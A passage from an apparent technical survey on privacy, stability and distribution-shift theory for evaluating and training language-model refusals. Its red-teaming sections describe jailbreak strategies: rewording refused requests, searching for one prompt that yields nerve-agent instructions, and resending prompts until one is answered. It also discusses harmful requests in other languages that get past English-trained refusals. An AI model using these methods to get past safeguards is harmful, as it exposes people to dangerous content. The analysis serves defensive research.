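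2. The answers are therefore within τ of the averages on S* with probability at least 1 − η. But the program committed to them before anyone drew S*. Let q(D) be the average of q over the posterior. If an answer were more than τ + c away from q(D), it would miss the average on S* by more than τ with probability greater than c. Since such misses have a total probability of at most η, records that contain an answer like this have a total probability of at most η/c.
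3. Privacy keeps q(D) close to q(P). Take δ = 0. For any prompt x and position i in the sample, Bayes' rule gives Pr[zᵢ = x | record] / Pr[zᵢ = x] = Pr[record | zᵢ = x] / Pr[record]. Changing one prompt changes the probability of the record by a factor of at most e^ε, so the right-hand side lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The record thus makes no prompt much more or less likely to be in the sample, and q(D) differs from q(P) by at most e^ε − 1. If δ is positive, a few rare records may reveal more, which adds 2d to the difference except with probability δ/d.
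4. The distance from the answer to q(P) is at most the distance from the answer to q(D) plus the distance from q(D) to q(P).

Step 3 fails for the majority vote. Exact scores are perfectly accurate on the sample, so step 2 holds, but 10,000 of them reveal a great deal about which prompts are in the sample. Given those scores, the vote's average over the posterior is 79%, while its average over P is 50%. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (Shenfeld and Ligett, 2023) proves that this difference, q(D) − q(P), equals the covariance, over prompts drawn from P, between q and the factor by which the record raises or lowers a prompt's probability. In the example, the prompts that the vote gets right are slightly more probable given the scores.

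The usual remedy is to add random noise to each answer. Suppose the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to all 10,000 scores. The noise is ten times as large as the chance fluctuations that the vote relies on, so the developer reverses filters almost at random. The vote then scores about 53% on the test prompts, close to its true score of 50%, but each answer is typically wrong by five points.

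### How much data the questions require

The table gives the number of prompts needed to answer k questions with error at most τ, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| How the questions arise | How the program answers | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All fixed in advance | Plain averages | log k / τ² |
| In r batches, each chosen after the previous batch | A private method that pays only for batches that cause overfitting | r log k / τ² |
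| One at a time, each after the last answer | Plain averages, or fresh prompts for every question | k / τ² |
| One at a time, each after the last answer | Averages with added noise | √k / τ² |

The batch result comes from Dwork and colleagues, and the √k result from Bassily and colleagues. The majority vote needs only two batches, first the 10,000 filters and then the vote, so it is much easier to guard against than you would expect from its 10,001 questions. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), an analyst who knows the number of batches can estimate in advance how reliable the results will be.

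The √k rate is close to the best possible. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Fish, Reyzin and Rubinstein, 2017) lists a lower bound of the same order, √k/τ². Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can answer many more than n² adaptive questions from n data points. Their attacks encrypt each question so that the program can read it only on the data points it holds and cannot work out the true answer another way. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) still describes the √k dependence as essentially tight.

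Slower programs can answer exponentially many questions, but their running time grows with the number of possible data points, and there are far too many possible prompts to run such a program on them. A more practical gain is possible when the questions share a structure. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) uses the transfer theorem to replace √k with a measure of that structure, which is never larger than √k and can be much smaller.

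The noise also has to be secret. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, 2026) prove that a questioner with unlimited computing power can defeat any program without randomness after about n questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The questioner lists all the samples that fit the answers so far and finds a question for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of them. Once few samples remain, they ask something that is true of the sample and false of most other data. A program with b secret random bits fails after about n + b questions. If the questioner has only realistic computing power, a program can use pseudorandom numbers derived from the data instead.

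Jung and colleagues say that the literature "has had little impact on practice", mainly because the guarantees beat fresh data only when the dataset is enormous. Their own proof improves the constants considerably. For 10,001 questions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires roughly 900,000 prompts, whereas fresh prompts for every question would take about 6.5 million. Below roughly 300 questions, using fresh prompts takes fewer in total. With the developer's 10,000 prompts and 10,001 questions, the formula gives no useful guarantee, even though modest noise defeats the majority vote. The bound has to hold against the cleverest possible questioner, although most developers don't choose their questions to mislead themselves.

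Safety tests have an advantage here because the failures they count are usually rare. Privacy requires noise in proportion to the range of a question, which is 1 for a yes/no score, but a score that equals 1 on only 1% of prompts has a variance of about 0.01. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) scales the noise to each question's standard deviation and gives a bound on the expected error that scales the same way. Shenfeld and Ligett show that ordinary Gaussian noise gives such a guarantee with high probability. For an error of half a percentage point on questions about 1% failure rates, their guarantee needs a sample about a hundred times smaller than the privacy-based one does, ignoring constants and logarithms.

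All but a few of these results assume that the data points are independent. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers understand much less about correlated data. A developer should therefore count reworded copies of one request as a single data point.

### The reusable holdout

A developer often needs to know only whether a result from the training data still holds on other data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that checks this. It keeps a second set of prompts, the holdout, which the developer never sees.

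For each question, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little noise, it returns the training average. The developer could already compute that number, so they learn only that the two averages roughly agree. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout average with noise and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

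Nearly all the information about the holdout escapes through the answers that reveal overfitting. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than its square. The required size of the holdout is of order

(log(k/η)/τ²) · √B

up to a further logarithmic factor. Without the √B, this is what k questions fixed in advance would need.

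To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points and 10,000 attributes, none related to the labels. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes were weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulations used less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work outside the conditions its guarantee covers, at least against this analyst.

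### Three ways to red-team a model

The transfer theorem directly covers the reuse of a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a developer measures how often a system complies with 10,000 harmful prompts, changes the system prompt or a filter, and measures again with the same prompts. Each version of the system defines one question, namely what share of the prompts it complies with. The theorem would also cover an outside red team that submits attack methods and sees only a noisy success rate for each.

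Here the scoring program must be private, but the theorem does not restrict how the developer trained the model. The developer must learn about the prompts only through the scoring. A developer who reads ten of the prompts that got through, to understand what went wrong, has seen ten data points exactly, and adding noise to the scores cannot undo that. Developers have good reasons to read failures, so they may want one set of prompts for reading and another for scoring. The guarantee also covers only prompts from the distribution that the scoring set was drawn from.

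**Running a fixed attack on fresh requests.** An automated attack might send the model a harmful request, reword it in response to each refusal, and give up after 20 attempts. Although the rewording depends on the model's replies, the whole attack is a fixed procedure that takes a request and a model and either succeeds or fails. Its success is therefore a test function, so distributional generalization applies. If the training algorithm is TV-stable, the attack's average success rates on training requests and on fresh requests from P differ by at most ρ.

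This holds even if the red team designs the attack after studying the model. Studying the model, designing an attack and running it on a given request is a procedure that takes a request and a model, so it also defines a test function, provided the red team has not seen the training data by some other route. The bound applies to the average success of that procedure, and a different red team could do much better.

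**Searching for the worst prompt.** An attacker who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs only one prompt that works. If a model complies with one in a million prompts from P, its average failure rate is very low, but the attacker can still succeed by finding one of those prompts or writing one that P would never produce. None of the theorems above limits this attacker's success, because they all bound the difference between a sample average and a true average, and the attacker isn't estimating an average. The transfer theorem protects a hidden dataset against questions about its averages. The attacker is instead sending prompts to a hidden model, and a reply that is faithful to the model may be harmful.

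If training is differentially private, replacing one training example hardly changes the probability that this attacker succeeds. This follows from the post-processing lemma, because the attacker's prompts and the model's replies are all computations on the trained model. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attack that succeeds half the time would still succeed at least 45% of the time after one example is replaced. This stability holds whether the attack's success rate is high or low.

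### Privacy for an algorithm's own randomness

A separate group of theorems covers inputs that an adversary chooses freely. These theorems use differential privacy to hide the algorithm's random choices, and the data need no protection.

Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, studied algorithms that process a long stream of items with little memory. One such algorithm estimates the number of different visitors to a website by tracking a random fraction of possible visitors and scaling up the count. The estimate is probably accurate for any stream fixed in advance. But an adversary who watches the estimate can find out which visitors the algorithm tracks, because only they make the estimate rise. The adversary can then send thousands of untracked visitors without changing the estimate.

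Hassidim and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm, each with its own random string, and publish a differentially private median of their estimates. The collection of random strings serves as the "dataset" in the privacy definition. Suppose each copy is accurate with probability at least 9/10 on any fixed stream. The adversary builds the stream from private outputs, so the stream is also a private function of the strings. The theorem that private questions generalise therefore applies to the question of whether a copy with a given random string is accurate on this stream. With ε = 1/100, the share of the actual copies that are accurate is within 1/10 of the probability that a fresh copy would be. Therefore, with high probability, at least 8/10 of the copies are accurate at every moment, and so is the median.

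This argument avoids the problem of distribution shift. The theorem requires the "data points" to be independent draws from one distribution, and here they are random strings that the algorithm's owner generates. The adversary controls the inputs but cannot influence how the owner draws the strings.

The number of copies needed depends on how often the published estimate has to change. A count that climbs to a million in steps of 10% changes about 145 times, however many visitors arrive. An earlier method by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues used a new copy for each change. With the private median, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of changes, apart from logarithmic factors. *A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) combines this method with a rival one to get the advantages of both.

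*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the deletion of training data. When people ask a company to remove their records, retraining from scratch is expensive, so unlearning algorithms update the existing model in a way that should give nearly the same result. Many of these algorithms have guarantees only for requests that do not depend on the random choices made in training. Requests may depend on those choices if people ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. Gupta and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds, in a weaker form, if everything the company publishes is differentially private with respect to the random choices. When δ is negligible, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order ε²m, where m is the number of independent random draws. With a million draws, ε would have to be well below 0.001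 for this loss to be small.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the older methods fail in practice by attacking a well-known one, SISA, on three image datasets. Their adaptive requests produced models that clearly differed from retrained ones. A small amount of noise stopped the attacks, even though it was too small for the theorem to apply. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves a related result in which the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of adaptive requests. It also shows that the deletion guarantee can fail after a single adaptive request if the models reveal too much about the remaining records.

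### What a language model would need

None of these theorems concerns language models, but we can see what a version for refusals would require. Suppose a developer trains many classifiers to screen prompts, each with a different random seed, and blocks a prompt when a noisy majority vote favours blocking. The theory fits a yes/no screen better than the language model itself, because paragraphs of text have no obvious median.

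The developer would have to keep the seeds and the classifiers secret. An attacker who could download them could search for a prompt that defeats most of the classifiers without learning anything from the replies. If the system instead drew new random numbers for every reply, there would be nothing to leak, as Gupta and colleagues observe of deletion methods that draw their random numbers after each request. But the attacker would then get a new chance with every attempt. If a model refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.9, independently each time, someone who sends it 50 times gets at least one compliant reply with probability 99.5%. A vote among fixed, secret classifiers gives nearly the same verdict each time the prompt is sent.

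There would also have to be a limit on the number of queries, or on the number of answers that use up privacy. Without its constant and logarithmic factors, the formula of Hassidim and colleagues gives about 100 copies times the square root of the number of such answers, or 100,000 copies for a million answers. The limit would have to apply to all users together, because an attacker can open many accounts. The technique that lets unchanged estimates use up little privacy in streaming might do the same for clear verdicts here.

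The hardest requirement to meet is the initial guarantee for fixed inputs. For every harmful prompt, including those nobody has thought of, at least nine out of ten seeds would have to yield a classifier that blocks it. Streaming algorithms have proofs of this kind because mathematicians can analyse exactly how the random choices affect the result. For trained classifiers, an ordinary test shows only that those trained with the seeds in use block most prompts from P. Some prompts may still get past nearly every classifier, whatever its seed, because all of them learned from the same data and share its gaps. An attacker who finds such a prompt defeats the vote without learning anything about the seeds.

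## Theorems about inputs of a different kind

Suppose that every prompt from P is in English, and that a training algorithm returns the same model whatever data it is given. That model refuses harmful requests written in English and complies with everything else. The algorithm is perfectly stable and private because its output doesn't depend on its data. The model makes no errors on the training set or on fresh prompts from P, but if the prompts from Q are in Zulu, it complies with every harmful one.

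An algorithm that always returned a model refusing harmful requests in every language would have the same stability and the same scores on P. A theorem that assumes only stability and good behaviour in training therefore can't guarantee anything about refusals in Zulu.

Real algorithms learn from their data, but the data may not determine how a model responds to other prompts either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a simple counting argument, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. A model either refuses or answers each prompt on a finite list, and the training data fix the right response to some of them. For any remaining prompt, exactly half of the rules that fit the training data refuse it and half answer it. Only the inductive bias of the training process can favour some of these rules over others. A pretrained model that already represents a Zulu request much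 like its English translation may well extend its refusals to Zulu, but β and ρ do not measure that tendency.

### Reproducible behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Stability does limit one thing about Q. Uniform stability applies to "every possible test point", as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, and that includes Zulu prompts even if P has none. Take the loss to be the compliance score, and let F(S) be the expected failure rate on Q after training on S, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Replacing one training example changes the expected loss on each prompt by at most β, so it changes F(S) by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of S,

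|F(S) − E[F(S)]| ≤ β · √(n ln(2/η)/2)

With n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014 for β = 0.0001 and 0.14 for β = 0.001. The same inequality applies to two developers who start from the same model, use the same algorithm and each draw their own 10,000 examples from P. For β = 0.0001, with 95% probability, their expected failure rates in Zulu differ by at most 0.02. Stability therefore makes behaviour on Q reproducible, but both failure rates could still be close to 100%.

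The factor √n matters more for behaviour on Q than for fresh prompts from P. Feldman and Vondrak showed that the generalization gap on P can be small even when β = 1/√n, but no similar improvement is possible on Q. Suppose a model is always perfect in English, so its gap on P is zero. Its probability of complying with harmful Zulu requests is 1/2, plus β/2 for each training prompt with an even number of characters and minus β/2 for each one with an odd number, with the total limited to between 0 and 1. Replacing one example changes this probability by at most β. With β = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.36 across training sets. Roughly one training set in six would produce a model that always complies in Zulu, and another one in six would produce a model that never does.

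The bound also averages over random seeds. An algorithm could toss a coin and return a model that refuses only in English on heads and one that refuses in every language on tails. This algorithm is perfectly stable, yet two runs on the same data may behave in opposite ways in Zulu. Experiments are needed to measure how much real fine-tuning runs differ from seed to seed.

Weaker definitions of stability don't guarantee even this. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, describe on-average stability, which averages the change in loss over prompts from the training distribution P. This bounds the expected gap on P, but if P is English, it doesn't limit changes in loss on Zulu prompts. The definition in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers only changes in loss on training examples, so it wouldn't limit changes on Zulu prompts either.

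For a TV-stable algorithm, the bound holds for every test function with ρ in place of β. But with 10,000 examples, the bound is informative only if ρ is below about 0.007, and a privacy guarantee with ε = 0.1 gives ρ = 0.05. Typical privacy guarantees are therefore too weak to show that two independent samples lead to similar behaviour on Q. These guarantees are more useful when only a few examples change. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing ten examples multiplies the failure rate in Zulu by at most e, about 2.7.

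### When the training distribution covers the new inputs

To guarantee that behaviour on Q is good, a developer has to assume something about how Q relates to P. One option is to assume that no prompt is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, and that the right response to each prompt stays the same. Each failure then counts at most Λ times as much under Q, so

failure rate on Q ≤ Λ · (failure rate on P)

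If the model fails on 0.1% of prompts from P and Λ is 50, it fails on at most 5% of prompts from Q. A ratio of 50 could arise if one in 200 prompts from P is in Zulu, compared with one in four from Q. The 5% is the worst case, in which all the failures on P are in Zulu.

When P contains no Zulu, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no limit. A developer can still split Q into a part that P covers with ratio Λ and a part that it does not. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this split in *Beyond Perturbations* to bound how often a classifier declines to answer, and the same reasoning applies to failures. If 2% of prompts from Q are of kinds that P hardly ever produces, the limit in the example rises from 5% to 7%.

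Stability is more useful in this setting than the factor of 50 suggests. Let w(z) = Q(z)/P(z) be the density ratio for each example, and multiply each training example's loss by its w. The swap proof from the theory of fresh inputs still works. Exchanging zᵢ and z′ gives

E[w(zᵢ) · ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[w(z′) · ℓ(A(S′), z′)]

and the expected failure rate on Q is E[w(z′) · ℓ(A(S), z′)]. These differ by at most β times the average of w over P. That average is always 1, so the reweighted training failure rate matches the failure rate on Q to within β in expectation, however large Λ is.

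With 10,000 training prompts, a failure rate of 0.1% means ten failures. If all ten are among the 50 or so Zulu prompts, the reweighted rate is 5%. If all ten are in English, it is below 0.1%. The developer can check which is the case, although an estimate that depends so heavily on 50 prompts is noisy. Stability therefore carries training behaviour over to any distribution that P covers, but it can't supply the coverage. Li and colleagues' result on preference training needs a coverage assumption for much the same reason.

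### Distances between distributions

Other bounds replace the density ratio with a distance between P and Q. One is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of prompts. The failure rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most this distance. TV stability uses the same distance, but between distributions of trained models rather than of prompts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version of the bound that also allows the right responses to differ between P and Q. They note that nobody can estimate the total-variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

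Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, give a bound in which stability and shift appear side by side. For a loss between 0 and 1, it becomes

E[loss on Q] − E[training loss] ≤ √(γ/2 + r/(2n))

Here γ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, which measures how poorly Q accounts for data drawn from P, and r is the mutual information between the training set and the model, or roughly how much the model reveals about its data. Privacy limits r, but neither more privacy nor more data reduces γ. For an ε-private algorithm with δ = 0, r/n is at most ε²/2, which is 0.005 when ε = 0.1. For discrete data, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) proves that the gap of a private algorithm shrinks to zero as n grows even if ε stays fixed, but it covers only fresh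 data from the training distribution.

When the share of prompts in Zulu rises from one in 200 to one in four, γ is about 0.26. For a perfectly stable algorithm, r = 0 and the bound on the gap is 0.362. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.365, so nearly all of it comes from the shift. Masiha and colleagues conclude that a limited amount of overfitting does no harm when the distributions differ, since r can grow to about nγ before it matters as much as the shift. They add that each additional training example helps less once γ dominates.

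The table compares the three bounds for a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts, both in training and on P. P and Q differ only in the share of Zulu.

| Limit on the failure rate on Q | Zulu rises from 0.5% to 25% | Zulu rises from 0 to 10% | Zulu rises from 0 to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density ratio | 5% | None | None |
| Total-variation distance | 24.6% | 10.1% | None |
| Divergence, for a perfectly stable algorithm | 36.3% | 23.1% | None |

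The density ratio gives the best limit when every kind of input in Q also appears in P. The distances help when unfamiliar inputs are a small part of Q, because the limits they give allow for the model failing on all of those inputs.

### The domain-adaptation bound

All three of these bounds ignore what kinds of model training might produce. Ben-David and colleagues take this into account. Let H be the class of classifiers from which training chooses. For every classifier in H, they prove that

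error on Q ≤ error on P + ½d + λ

The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. The term λ is the lowest total error on P and Q that a single classifier in H can achieve.

To see why this holds, let h be the trained classifier and h* the one that achieves λ. The error rate of h on Q is at most the rate at which it disagrees with h* on Q, plus the error rate of h* on Q. The two classifiers disagree on Q at most ½d more often than on P. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

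Suppose H contains both the English-only rule and the rule that refuses harmful requests in every language. They agree on all of P but disagree on every harmful request in Zulu, so ½d is at least the share of such requests in Q. If the developer had good reason to exclude the English-only rule and others like it from H, ½d could be small. The bound therefore accounts for inductive bias through the choice of H. Stability keeps the first term, the error on P, close to the training error, but doesn't change d or λ.

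A developer can estimate d from unlabelled prompts, but its sampling error depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 unlabelled prompts each from P and Q, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 1.8, so the bound guarantees nothing. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

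The most direct way to reduce the effect of the shift is to label some prompts from Q. If training gives weight α to labelled examples from Q and 1 − α to those from P, the shift terms in Ben-David and colleagues' analysis are multiplied by 1 − α. If α is too high, the result depends on the small sample from Q. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, an intermediate α did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

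Without labels from Q, a developer has to rely on strong assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider three of them:

- Unlabelled inputs from P and Q look similar.
- Some classifier in H does well on both.
- The right label for each input is the same under P and Q.

They prove that the third assumption combined with only one of the others is not enough. The English-only example satisfies the second and third but not the first. They also study reweighting the training data to resemble unlabelled data from Q. They describe pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Training on reweighted data may therefore not produce a better model. This does not contradict the reweighted swap proof, which estimates the failure rate of a stable algorithm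 when P covers Q and the developer knows the ratio.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that learning can require an enormous number of samples even under very strong assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect classifier for Q. The number needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabelled samples from Q, which are usually much easier to get.

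### Training for the worst distribution

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on P. Distributionally robust training chooses a set of distributions and minimises the average loss on whichever one is worst for the model. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers every distribution in the set, so the choice of set determines how far the guarantee extends.

One natural set contains every Q whose density ratio to P is at most Λ. For a yes/no compliance score, the worst Q in this set puts as much probability as it can on the failures, so its failure rate is Λ times the rate on P, up to a maximum of 1. The model with the lowest failure rate on P therefore also has the lowest worst-case failure rate. With graded losses, the robust objective can lead to a different choice of model because it puts more weight on the prompts with the highest loss.

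Dividing the data into groups can change the result for yes/no scores too. Suppose one model fails only on Zulu prompts, 20% of the time, while another fails on 0.5% of prompts in every language. If one prompt in 200 is in Zulu, ordinary training selects the first model, because its overall failure rate is 0.1%. Training to minimise the failure rate in the worst language selects the second. If the share of Zulu prompts then rises to a quarter, the first model fails on 5% of all prompts and the second still fails on 0.5%.

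Stability complements this method because it limits the expected gap within each group that appears in the training data. But a developer can't compute the loss on Zulu prompts without any Zulu prompts. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) also note in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* that methods of this kind do not always beat ordinary training in comparisons across datasets.

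### Learning when to abstain

Another approach is to let a classifier decline to answer. The developer could, for example, use a screening classifier that passes uncertain prompts to a human reviewer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a classifier can have a low error rate on any Q, even one that does not overlap with P. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled prompts from P and a batch of unlabelled prompts from Q.

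1. Train a classifier h on the labelled prompts.
2. Search for another classifier c in the same class that agrees with h on every training prompt but disagrees with it on more than a small share of the batch.
3. Abstain on every prompt where c and h disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the rest of the batch until no such c remains.

If h is the English-only rule, c can be the rule that refuses harmful requests in every language. The two agree on all the training prompts and disagree on harmful requests in Zulu, so the classifier abstains on those instead of letting them through.

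The proof assumes that the class contains the correct rule. If h still made many errors on the accepted part of the batch, the correct rule would qualify as c, and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm never abstains on a training prompt, so it rarely abstains on fresh prompts from P. With n labelled prompts from P, n unlabelled prompts from Q and a class of VC dimension v, both the error rate on Q and the abstention rate on P are of order √(v/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible in general. For v = 10 and a million prompts of each kind, their formula limits errors to about 7% of prompts from Q and abstentions to about 3.4% of prompts from P, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 of each, the limit on errors is 57%.

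A weaker limit applies to abstentions on Q. Their rate is at most the rate on P plus the total-variation distance between P and Q, so if all the new prompts are in Zulu, the classifier may abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal abstention can itself be harmful and recommend collecting more varied data in such cases.

In a second version of the theorem, an attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm can choose the whole batch, but the classifier sees the batch before deciding where to abstain. A chatbot normally has to answer each prompt before the next one arrives, and an attacker can use those answers. The theorem also limits only the share of errors in the batch, so a few harmful prompts may still get through. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version on images of handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters, then added capitals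 or many copies of images the classifier got wrong. The method was highly accurate on the images it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or the attacker's copies.

The theorem is harder to use when no rule in the class is perfect. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) cites simple examples in which the best rule has a small error rate κ, and any learner must have an error or abstention rate of order √κ. If people disagree about 1% of labels, so that κ is 0.01, that rate is around 10%.

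Computation is another obstacle. Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset, which is intractable even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a seemingly easier task, in which the learner may only accept or reject the whole batch. They prove that an efficient algorithm for this task would yield one for abstaining prompt by prompt. Both tasks are therefore hard in general even for halfspaces, which classify inputs by comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Assumptions about P can remove the difficulty, as can letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the batch. A developer might do this by writing new prompts and paying people to label them.

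*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to systems that act over many steps and can hand control to an expert. It concludes that to get a guarantee under arbitrary shift, we must either assume some structure or "give up on committing to an action everywhere".

### Bounds that a developer could compute

Several recent bounds use quantities that a developer can measure. Zou and colleagues divide the possible inputs into K regions and assume that the trained model's loss varies little within each one. Their bound on how far the loss on Q can exceed the training loss depends on this variation, on how differently the training set and a sample from Q are spread across the regions, and on sampling error. With 100 regions, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling error term is about 0.36.

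This assumption concerns prompt robustness, not algorithmic stability. The English-only model violates it if an English request and its Zulu translation fall in the same region, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 between them. Zou and colleagues also relate how much the loss varies within a region to sharpness, a form of parameter robustness that measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change. They prove this connection only for networks with one hidden layer.

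Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address a problem with earlier bounds that compare the right labels under P and Q at each input. If P never produces a certain input, its label under P is arbitrary, so the comparison has no meaning there. Chen and Xia instead match inputs from P with nearby inputs from Q and compare the labels of each pair. Their bound is

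error on Q ≤ error on P + a · (distance between paired inputs) + b · (difference between their labels)

The distance and the difference are averages over the pairs. The factor a depends on how quickly the model's output can change with its input, and b depends on how quickly the loss changes with the label.

For the English-only model, suppose each Zulu request is paired with its English translation at a distance of 0.1. The output changes from refusal to compliance over that distance, so a must be at least 10. The second term is then at least 1, which correctly allows for complete failure.

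Chen and Xia tested the bound on data about how mutations affect enzyme stability. They trained a three-layer network on the largest enzyme family, and the estimated bounds closely followed its errors on 179 other families. But the method needs labelled data from Q, and a developer who has such data can measure the failure rate on Q directly. The method's main advantage is that it separates the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of different labels. For a full language model, the developer would also need a useful value of a, even though a tiny change in a prompt can turn a refusal into compliance.

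In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead computed stability itself. At each training step, their method tracks a region containing all the weights that training could reach if up to k examples were replaced, then calculates how much the loss could vary across that region. To turn these results for one dataset into a bound on the expected gap, they consider increasing numbers of replacements and give less weight to more distant datasets. The method does not assume a convex loss or a particular step-size schedule, and its bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous ones.

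They applied it to hate-speech classifiers built on three language models with roughly one to two billion parameters each: Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained only a small classification layer, which takes the language model's internal representation of a text as input. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper and training runs get longer, because the calculated region grows to include many weights that training could never reach. The method cannot yet handle fine-tuning a whole language model.

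Their main guarantee applies to fresh data from P. In a two-dimensional example, they found that the input whose loss could change most when replacing a training example is usually far from any observed data. Averaging over P tightens the bound by giving such inputs little or no weight, but these inputs often matter for Q.

The intermediate calculations could still be somewhat useful for unfamiliar prompts. For a given Zulu prompt, they bound how much the trained classifier's loss could change if up to k training examples were replaced. The bound applies to one run with its random choices fixed, so unlike β, it is not averaged over seeds. A developer could use it to show that the classifier's verdict on that prompt does not depend on any single training example, but would still need a Zulu speaker to judge whether the verdict is right.

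## Experiments that make training more stable

Typical privacy guarantees allow much larger gaps than developers usually see, so the theorems don't show how much stability helps in practice. Some early evidence comes from classifiers of images and short texts, and more recent experiments train language models on human preferences.

### Classifiers with known groups

Kulynych and colleagues trained image classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, which they divided into four groups by sex and by whether the person is blond. Blond men are rare in the data, and the classifiers did worst on them. With ordinary training, accuracy on blond men was much higher for training images than for new ones. DP-SGD narrowed this gap, and stronger privacy narrowed it further.

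A common way to improve accuracy on a rare group is importance sampling, which draws the group's examples more often during training. It had little effect on ordinary training, probably because a large network can fit every training image of a blond man however often those images appear. With DP-SGD, for ε between 2 and 12, it cut the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy by 40 to 60 points. Overall accuracy was about 8 points lower than with DP-SGD alone.

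The theorem on distributional generalization predicts the direction of these results but not their size, because it allows a gap of 76 points at ε = 2 and almost 100 at ε = 12. If the gaps are small at these values, the reason must be something about clipping and noise that the guarantee does not capture.

Kulynych and colleagues also tried keeping the noise and dropping the clipping, with mixed results. These versions have no privacy guarantee, so the theorem does not apply. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, importance sampling reached 71.9% accuracy on the worst group with noise and 64.3% with a standard penalty on large weights. On a dataset of plant and animal photographs, adding noise to a method that trains directly on the worst group's loss lowered worst-group accuracy from 67.3% to 56.4%. The best result on CelebA, 89.0%, came from reweighting the groups with neither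 privacy nor noise.

Noise was more clearly useful in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has slightly altered. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy was about 30 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Gradient noise cut this gap to less than 10 points. A small amount of noise also improved accuracy on attacked test images, but larger amounts reduced it. Stopping training early worked about as well.

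These experiments test only mild kinds of distribution shift. Blond men appeared in the training data, so only the group's weight changed, and the researchers knew which images showed them. A developer would be in the same position with 50 Zulu prompts, all labelled as Zulu, in a set of 10,000. The experiments don't show what happens to a group missing from the training data. The CIFAR-10 experiment measured whether robustness to an attack carried over to new images, not to new kinds of attack.

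### Private preference training

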